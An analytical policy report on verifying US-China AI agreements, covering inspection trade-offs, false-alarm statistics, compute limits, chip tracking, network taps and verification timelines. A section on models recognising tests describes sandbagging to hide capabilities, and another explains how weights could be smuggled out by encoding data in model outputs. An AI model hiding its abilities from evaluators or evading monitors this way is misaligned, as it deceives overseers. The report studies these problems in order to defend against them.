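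Nuclear verification has also been less reliable than the silo example suggests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards focused on facilities that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Other governments discovered these weapons programmes, or the countries running them gave them up, before they produced a bomb. AI inspectors might not have as much time. Countries may also fail to agree on limits even when weapons are easy to count. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

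### The transparency-security trade-off

When monitoring from outside is not enough, a government has to let its rival's inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom do. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. The paper calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

Inspections must therefore reveal enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first condition sets a minimum level of transparency and the second sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

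The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If one leaves out the discounting of future payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's condition for cheating not to pay is:

[λ + *τ*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the cheat would lose if the agreement ended, *G* is the advantage from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since either success or detection ends the agreement. The right side is the expected gain.

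Suppose that *S* is 1.5, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 48 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, they need at least an 84 percent chance. If monitoring that detects more than 70 percent of efforts would expose too many military secrets, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. Rapid progress in AI could rule out an agreement in this way, because a country that can build a decisive system quickly needs closer monitoring.

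Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections exposed no secrets, rivals could always find a level of monitoring that supported an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. They would not need to trust each other, because each would see any violation in time to respond as it would have without the agreement. On this view, the distrust in the trust game matters mainly because it is too risky for governments to let each other inspect.

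Arms control in the 1920s and 1930s fits the theory well. Large warships took years to build in open shipyards, so the great powers limited them by treaty and relied on spies and newspapers to catch violations. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers, and only intrusive inspections would have revealed the change. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. Limits on AI, like limits on aircraft, would be harder to check than limits on warships.

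Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows how easily a rival can misread a refusal to allow inspections. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. A Chinese refusal to open a military data centre, or an American refusal to open a laboratory such as Anthropic's, would be similarly weak evidence of cheating.

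### Why the range is narrow for AI

Because AI has both civilian and military uses, inspectors have to look more closely to tell a permitted activity from a banned one. A closer look also exposes more that has nothing to do with the agreement, so states will accept less inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this dual use affects cooperation between states. Daley summarises the paper's contrast between a missile silo and a fermenter, which could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of a company's trade secrets.

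Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself. The monitor could also use these to work out how fast the other country can mobilise its computing power, which sites serve the military and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The country handing over the records also has to consider what a future AI system might infer from them. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also gives the country being inspected more reason to withhold data.

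With AI, commercial secrets matter as much as military ones. Private companies own the leading American models, and their training methods are among their most valuable assets. After the quarrel over distillation, the companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Similarly, the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because effective inspections would have covered the civilian biotechnology industry. China probably has more to fear for its political and military secrets than the United States does, since Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal more about a closed state than an open one.

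Some inspections would expose little sensitive information. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would see its layout, machines and cabling, which are what the visit is meant to check. They recommend keeping military equipment away from AI data centres so that these visits remain acceptable. Inspection becomes more difficult when inspectors ask what the machines are computing.

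Asking a narrower question can also make more promises checkable. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer sites. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor at the exit could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Researchers are trying to develop similar checks for computing, using cryptography and specialised hardware.

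An independent body could inspect both countries and report only whether each had complied, but both would have to trust it to resist spies and report violations honestly. Governments could also ask each other only to declare large training runs, not to forgo them. A country would gain less by cheating, so the promise would need less monitoring. Daley cautions that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival even the warning that a declaration provides.

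The minimum verification an agreement needs also depends on how much doubt politicians will tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement established that seven inspections were the right number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, in which opponents of an agreement cite every conceivable form of evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

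### What an alarm proves

Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a country that complied might be punished anyway. Their basic model has no false alarms, but any real system for monitoring AI would produce some. For example, a sudden rise in a data centre's power use could come from a secret training run or a popular new product.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing is cheating. Its monitoring detects cheating 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of cases where Beijing is complying. In 1,000 such situations, Beijing cheats in 100, and the monitoring detects 80 of them. Beijing complies in the other 900, and 45 of those produce false alarms. Since 80 of the 125 alarms are correct, an alarm should raise Washington's estimate of the chance of cheating from 10 to 64 percent. Beijing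 is also cheating in 20 of the 875 situations with no alarm, so the absence of an alarm should lower the estimate to about 2.3 percent.

The result depends heavily on the first estimate, even though the monitoring system is the same.

| Chance of cheating beforehand | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 17.4% |

If a neutral government starts by estimating a 1 percent chance that China is cheating, it should expect about six alarms in seven to be false. After a single alarm, it would think the accusation was probably mistaken, while an American official who started at 50 percent would be nearly certain it was right. Both could be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. If China were innocent, its leaders would know the accusation was mistaken and might conclude that the United States had wanted a pretext all along.

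False alarms also accumulate. If monitoring produces a result every month and errors are independent from month to month, a country that never cheats has a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Rivals who treated every alarm as a violation would soon be in disputes over violations that never happened. A second check helps a great deal. If the estimated chance that a country is cheating is 1 percent before any alarm, two alarms from independent sources of the same quality raise it to about 72 percent. But two instruments that both react to the same surge in electricity use are not independent, and together they provide little more evidence than one.

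The accuser may also have better evidence than it can show. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government that reveals what its spies found may also reveal how they found it. If it withholds the evidence, other countries have to take its word, as they have had to with many accusations of hacking, including those that followed the 2015 cyber agreement.

In a crisis, leaders might not have time for a second check. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese specialists warned in September that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. With so little time to gather new evidence, leaders would depend mostly on what they already believed about each other.

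### When models recognise a test

Capability tests let an inspector question a model directly instead of guessing from its electricity use. However, evaluators in 2026 found growing signs that some frontier models recognise when they are being tested. Such models can behave differently in ordinary use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they will behave there.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test and hide what it can do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a banned capability, and a test with the same error rates as in the earlier calculation would normally reveal it 80 percent of the time. A clean result then leaves a 2.3 percent chance that the model has the capability. If the model recognises half of such tests and hides the capability each time, the detection rate falls to 40 percent, and a clean result leaves a 6.6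 percent chance. If it recognises every test, a clean result offers no reassurance. A test that does reveal a dangerous capability is still good evidence, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks.

Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on a test, among the open challenges of model evaluation. A government could train a model to sandbag and, if inspectors noticed, say that the model had learned to do so by itself. Inspectors might find this very hard to disprove.

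Inspectors could make a test harder to recognise by imitating ordinary use. To do that well, however, they would need to know how companies, laboratories or armed forces use the model, which the other side wants to keep secret. An agreement therefore needs more transparency when models can recognise tests.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that they were testing the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate problem from locating chips or ruling out large training runs. Even with the right model, inspectors might still miss what it can do, because a model can conceal its capabilities in a properly conducted test.

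### Pledges of human control

The pledges that Biden and Xi made in Lima, and that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, concern how people and machines make decisions, which is even harder to observe than a training run. Neither came with a means of checking it, and the September 2026 measures have none either, as noted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

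The two governments would have to agree on what counts as a breach before anyone could find one. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that states share no clear definition of "human control", "human-in-the-loop" or "human-on-the-loop". "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person must approve an action, and "human-on-the-loop" that a person supervises and can intervene. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers from both countries, examines how to turn broad goals of this kind into "concrete, checkable claims". To be concrete, a promise of human control would have to name a specific requirement, such as that two officers must separately confirm every launch order.

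*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an arrangement that would satisfy the Lima pledge but defeat its purpose. Software processes all the data from satellites and radars and gives the national leader a confident recommendation to launch. The leader makes the decision, as promised, but has no other information to go on, and people tend to defer to computers. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic attack. An AI system relying only on that data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because recognising the mistake required looking beyond the data.

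Several kinds of evidence could still point to a breach, but most of them would be inconclusive:

- A published order or doctrine that gave a machine authority to launch would be conclusive, but a government breaking its word would hardly publish one.
- A defector or an intercepted document could be nearly as strong. The government that obtained it might have to keep it secret.
- Computer logs could show who approved an attack and when. The accused government would hold them and could alter them.
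- A response too fast for human judgement would suggest automation, although a commander might have approved it in advance.
- A captured drone might contain software able to choose targets by itself. That would not show whether an operator had chosen the target in a particular attack.

A missile launch would look the same from outside whether a person or a machine had ordered it, and by then proof of a breach would hardly matter. Visitors invited to watch officers at work could confirm that a human procedure exists, but not that the software has no way around it. Engineers could also change the software after the visit.

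The Lima pledge still has value, because neither government has much reason to break it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, and few leaders would want to give up that power. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating is small, so the agreement needs little transparency. Similarly, states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without formal verification partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Even so, Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machine launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

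The broader promise that Bessent described is different because commanders may have a strong motive to break it. If a rule requires human involvement, a commander defending a ship against a swarm of drones may still gain a great deal by letting software fire before a person can react, and the other side would have little chance of proving the violation. The motive is much weaker if the promise covers only the launch of major operations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested in May that experts from both countries work out what the nuclear pledge means in practice. The Shenzhen pledge needs the same work more urgently, because Washington and Beijing could currently agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a breach had occurred.

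## Methods for checking an AI agreement and how ready they are

A rule about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, avoids this problem because it can be stated as a number. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that neither country will host a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) without notifying the other. The figure is only an example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to ban the largest runs outright, whose limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

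A developer could break the rule at a data centre that inspectors already monitor, by hiding the run or understating its size, or it could use a data centre they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND, treats these as separate problems because a cheat will choose whichever route is less likely to be detected. Even perfect monitoring of known sites would not detect a run at a hidden one.

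Researchers have worked on such checks for only a few years. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tracking chips from the factory and re-running parts of declared training runs. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) mostly covered methods familiar to arms inspectors, such as satellites, power monitoring, site visits and whistleblower protection. In July 2025 the RAND paper and a report by Harack and colleagues described how to combine such methods into complete systems. Engineers began building some of the parts in 2026.

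The main methods differ in what inspectors get to see.

| Method | What inspectors receive | What it shows about the rule | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data and spying | Images, electricity records, intercepted messages | Sites large enough for a big run | Whatever spies happen to find |
| Chip registry | Records of production, sales and location | How much compute each owner has | The size and location of data centres |
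| On-site inspection | Access to the building and its machines | Whether the chips match the registry | Layout and equipment |
| Security features on chips | Signed records from the chips | What the chips ran, and how large the run was | Very little, if the features are secure |
| Network monitoring | Fingerprints of the data on the cables | Whether traffic matches the declared work | The volume and timing of traffic |
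| Re-running samples | Saved stages of the declared run | Whether the declaration is true | Code, data and weights, unless a shared facility protects them |
| Evaluation in a shared facility | Results of agreed tests | The size of the run and the model's abilities | Very little, if the facility is secure |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Statements from staff | Runs that nobody declared | Anything staff decide to mention |

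### Looking for data centres from outside

A developer hiding a forbidden training run has to hide the machines it runs on. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, roughly what developers get from Nvidia's H100. Ten thousand such chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. The table shows this arithmetic alongside Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what sites of each size look like.

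| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days | Large water-cooled equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 79 years | 289 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite monitoring works well for a limit of 10²⁶, because a single site small enough to pass for a hospital would need eight years to exceed it. If the limit were 10²⁴, one container could exceed it in under ten months. Governments would probably have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to link many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so ten buildings with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one with 10,000.

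The evidence that satellites can find the larger sites is thin. It comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government actively concealing a site might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

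Electricity records help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines and cold stores also draw steady power, so this pattern is only a reason to look closer. Analysts need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and in a rival country they would probably have to steal them. Spies can recruit staff and intercept messages without anyone's permission, but a third country has little way to check what they report. Governments already use all these methods and could apply them to the compute rule on the day it took effect.

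### Counting chips

A chip registry records each new chip at the factory, with its serial number, owner and location. Inspectors later visit a random sample to check whether the chips are at their listed locations. The total number of chips an owner has limits what it can train. A registry is practical because the supply chain is narrow. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors.

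Chips already in use are harder to register. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, expect that governments could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. One percent of that million, in one place, would be enough for the 289-day run.

Some of the missing chips were smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. A registry would require Chinese owners to declare these chips, so the US government would presumably have to promise not to punish those who did.

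Inspectors may be able to check a chip's location without a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers time how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. No government yet uses the method to enforce export controls, although existing technology would support it. The paper suggests that export controls could be used to test tools that a later AI agreement would need, but China may not want to help improve a tool that would be used to restrict its own access to chips.

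Cloud companies could also report customers who rent unusual amounts of compute, much as banks report suspicious payments. But a developer that trains on its own machines does not go through a cloud company, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

### Inspecting sites and securing chips

Inspectors at a declared data centre would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for hidden rooms. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the machines between visits. Sometimes the count alone would be enough. A site with 10,000 chips needs more than nine months to reach the limit by itself, so with a visit every six months it would have little chance of doing so unnoticed. A site with 100,000 chips can reach the limit in a month, so inspectors would also need to know what the machines are computing, which they cannot tell by looking. Visits could start as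 soon as the two governments agreed on access, and inspectors could draw on decades of practice in nuclear inspection.

Chips could keep the missing records themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors would add up the operations that all the chips performed for one model and compare the total with the limit. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and release only the result. Inspectors might then learn only whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

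Nvidia's recent chips already support confidential computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which they inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several of them. Harack thinks governments and companies could use this approach widely today for commercial models. Confidential computing is a risky choice for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

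Past flaws in such features support that caution. The RAND paper notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions, and that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Under an AI agreement, the party suspected of cheating would also have the chips in its own building and could take them apart. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

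### Recording network traffic

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because governments could add them to existing data centres and design them for security alone. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would work in three stages:

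1. The device copies the passing data and computes a hash of each block. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can reconstruct them.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the data centre's operator stores the data.
3. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where software compares them with the declared work.

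Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the light in the fibre. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspector can confirm that the hashes are correct, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

Under the compute rule, a developer that secretly trained a model in a monitored data centre would have to get it past the device to use it elsewhere. A large unexplained file would stand out, so the developer might hide the model inside ordinary traffic. A model's answers to the same question vary slightly for technical reasons, and the developer could choose the variations to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in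 under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, but the developer could still use the model inside the data centre.

Taps on the cables between chips could record the training itself, since the chips in a large run constantly exchange data. These taps are harder to build, and the strongest versions would require changing equipment whose designs companies keep secret or which they package together with the chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions such as whether the light will need amplifying after a splitter divides it, and whether factories could make the devices quickly enough.

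The device at the boundary looks closer to use. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. They published the design in June 2026, and it still needs testing as a whole.

### Re-running part of the work

Hashes show that nobody has altered a record since the device logged it. Inspectors can repeat some of the work to check whether the developer described it truthfully. The developer saves the state of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the state saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the state saved at its end.

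Random checks make a large lie hard to hide. Suppose a developer spends 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on training but declares only 0.9 × 10²⁶, and reports the other 0.6 × 10²⁶ as answering customers' questions. Then 40 percent of the records for this work are false. If every check of a false record exposes it, ten random checks have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of finding at least one. Smaller lies take more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that when 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding one. These probabilities depend on the share of records that are false, not on how much work the data centre does. But repeating even 1 percent of a 10²⁶-operation run to check it takes 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 1,000 chips for 29 days.

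A check may not expose a false record, because a developer could design data or code so that a short re-run gives the right answer even though the full run never took place. The RAND paper describes tests for some fakes but treats the problem as unsolved. Chips can also round numbers differently, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches even from an honest developer.

Inspectors cannot re-run work that the developer left out of its records. The RAND paper suggests putting power meters on the chips to detect such work. If the chips used more electricity or time than the declared work should need, they were probably doing something else as well. The estimate would have a margin of error, so a small secret run could go undetected.

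Two companies are trying out parts of this, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is operating racks of H100 servers for a government-funded red team to attack. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo's account gives no findings from either project, and a few racks are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

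### A facility both sides trust

Few companies would give a rival's government their code, training data and weights so that it could re-run their work. The RAND paper proposes dividing control of the computer that does the checking. The inspecting government supplies the chips and guards them. The inspected country guards the room, blocks wireless signals and controls what information leaves, which might be a single word such as "compliant". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side bring hardware it trusts, repeat the same work and compare the results.

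Under the compute rule, the facility would determine the size of the training run. If the two governments extended the rule, it could also test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Harack observes that inspectors have secrets to protect too, because a test of whether a model can explain how to make biological weapons may itself contain that information. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass. In a shared facility, neither side would have to reveal its secrets to the other.

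A mutually trusted data centre would put so much sensitive material in one place that a hidden transmitter or a bribed guard could expose the secrets of every developer that used it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists such a data centre among the mechanisms that need substantial work well before anyone relies on them. The OpenMined demonstration tested some of the software, but only with cooperating participants who had no reason to attack one another's equipment.

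### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large training run involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Under the RAND proposal, employees could confidentially review parts of what their employer had declared. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that no one would stand out by asking for a meeting. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts. To protect trade secrets, both governments would agree in advance on a narrow list of questions.

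If each of 100 people who knew about a secret training run had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent. With ten people, it would be about 10 percent. Governments can limit how many people know by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and the threat of prison would make each person less likely to report it. AI models are also taking over more of the engineering, so a secret run will need fewer people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so the two countries could set them up quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that treats talking to foreign inspectors as treason.

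### How long development would take

Estimates of the time needed range from months to most of a decade, partly because they cover different things.

| Source | What it would take time to build | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues | A demonstration of the device for a data centre's outside cables | A few months |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
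| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips with stronger security, in general use | 2–5 years |
| Harack and colleagues | Reliable checks on AI work in data centres | A few years of serious effort |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing Aarne and colleagues | Security mechanisms in hardware | 1.5–4 years to develop, then 4 years to deploy |

Estimates differ most on how long new chips would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to five years, including the time for the new chips to make up most of the world's stock. The figures from Aarne and colleagues add up to between five and a half and eight years. The time needed depends heavily on how fast the stock grows. If the world's compute doubled every year, chips made before the new design would provide only about 6 percent of it after four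 years.

That share is misleading for a fixed limit, though, because the old chips would still exist, and 10,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in 289 days. Governments would have to find them, retrofit them or wait for them to wear out. Both estimates may therefore be optimistic for the compute rule, unless retrofits work.

According to the RAND paper, staff-based methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The paper gives no dates for when the methods will be ready. Little money has gone into solving the technical problems. The paper counts $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected for related hardware after an announcement in 2025. Amodo reports that in July 2026, leading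 figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

Beijing is unlikely to install a monitoring device that only American engineers have examined. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how to carry out research on verification that both countries would trust. If engineers from both sides have to vet each design, development may take longer than these estimates suggest.

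### What several methods achieve together

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. Suppose three of them each miss half of all violations and each raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods when a country is complying. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same violation 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³), but at least one will raise a false alarm in 14.3 percent of the periods when the country is complying (1 − 0.95³), or about one in seven.

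The governments could decide to act only when two methods agree.

| | Violations missed | Honest periods that trigger a response |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 50% | 5% |
| Three methods, any alarm counts | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Three methods, two alarms needed | 50% | 0.7% |

Waiting for a second alarm nearly eliminates false accusations, but the three methods together then miss as many violations as one would alone. It is better to match the response to the evidence. The RAND paper suggests starting with a request for an explanation, which an honest government could usually provide after a single alarm. If doubts remain, the next steps would be a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the data centre and partial penalties.

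The 12.5 percent figure is too low if the methods tend to miss the same violations. Suppose the three methods are chip logs, network taps and re-running, and one violation in five takes place at a hidden site where none of them is present. Each method still misses 50 percent of violations overall if it misses 37.5 percent of those at known sites. Together they miss 20 percent + 80 percent × 0.375³, or about 24 percent, which is nearly twice the original figure. Adding equipment at known sites cannot bring this below 20 percent. A government that understood this would put every secret run at a hidden site, and the three methods would then miss them all.

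A shared weakness at the known sites could do similar damage. If the chip logs and network taps used the same faulty component, an attacker who found the fault could defeat both. False alarms can share a cause too. One wrong entry in the chip registry might make the power readings, the inspectors' count and the location check all look suspicious.

Combining different kinds of methods reduces this danger, and sometimes one method strengthens another. For example, a government that wants to tamper with monitoring devices needs engineers to do it, and any of them could become a whistleblower. For the compute rule, the most useful addition to the equipment at known sites would be a way to find hidden ones, such as a chip registry, satellites or people willing to report them.

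### Which rules governments could check

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could already verify agreements to pool resources for a joint project. They judge that governments could also verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse the knowledge. Developers could probably prove which version of a model they are running, which would let an auditor confirm that it is the version that passed its safety tests. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting of verification researchers, calls such proof feasible with current methods.

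The two governments could also start with part of the compute rule by declaring their large data centres, checking the lists against satellite images and counting the chips at each site. These checks would probably expose a government that built a 100,000-chip data centre and made little effort to hide it, but they would not show whether a declared site had carried out a run without giving notice.

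Closing that gap will take years of engineering. Inspectors would have to confirm the size of each declared run and show that the known data centres had done no other large-scale training, without learning how either country builds its models. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort would be enough for this. They are less sure about a system for detecting and responding to emergencies in data centres, which they rate as "maybe" within the same five years.

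Nobody has a dependable way to prove that a country has no small hidden cluster. That gap matters little while the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ it could defeat the rule. There is also no established way to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might do it, and notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore watch both the computers and the experts, but the paper predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would leave fewer experts to watch.

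## Why talks lapse: missing institutions and outside disputes

Even a verifiable rule needs officials who can draft it, negotiate it with the other government and make companies follow it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an office that can do all three. Presidents can announce a dialogue quickly, but someone has to staff it and provide answers between summits. The talks also have to survive the two countries' other disputes.

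Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the September meetings, calls the first difficulty the expertise-authority gap. Officials who can evaluate AI models have little power over decisions about them, which are made by officials who cannot evaluate the models. The question of whether a new model is too dangerous to release shows how the gap works in each government.

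### The question in Washington

Suppose an American company finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The government's largest group of model testers works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models. It can make recommendations but cannot delay a release.

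Other agencies know more about particular dangers. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency (NSA) has classified expertise in cyberattacks. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has pushed to lead on frontier models, but Asia Society considers the office a poor fit because its main work is defending networks and models can be dangerous in other ways.

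President Trump tried to connect some of these pieces in an executive order on 2 June 2026. Under the order, national security agencies coordinate with CAISI to run a classified test of cyber abilities, which determines which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they may decline. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

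When the government did act against a model that June, it used export regulations instead. Its order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, citing the risk that adversaries would get around the model's safeguards, and led the company to withdraw the model altogether. Brookings reports that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Export regulations had thus led to something close to a product recall, although no agency had ruled on whether Fable 5 was safe to release.

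CAISI has lost two directors this year. The White House forced out the first, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials said that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office.

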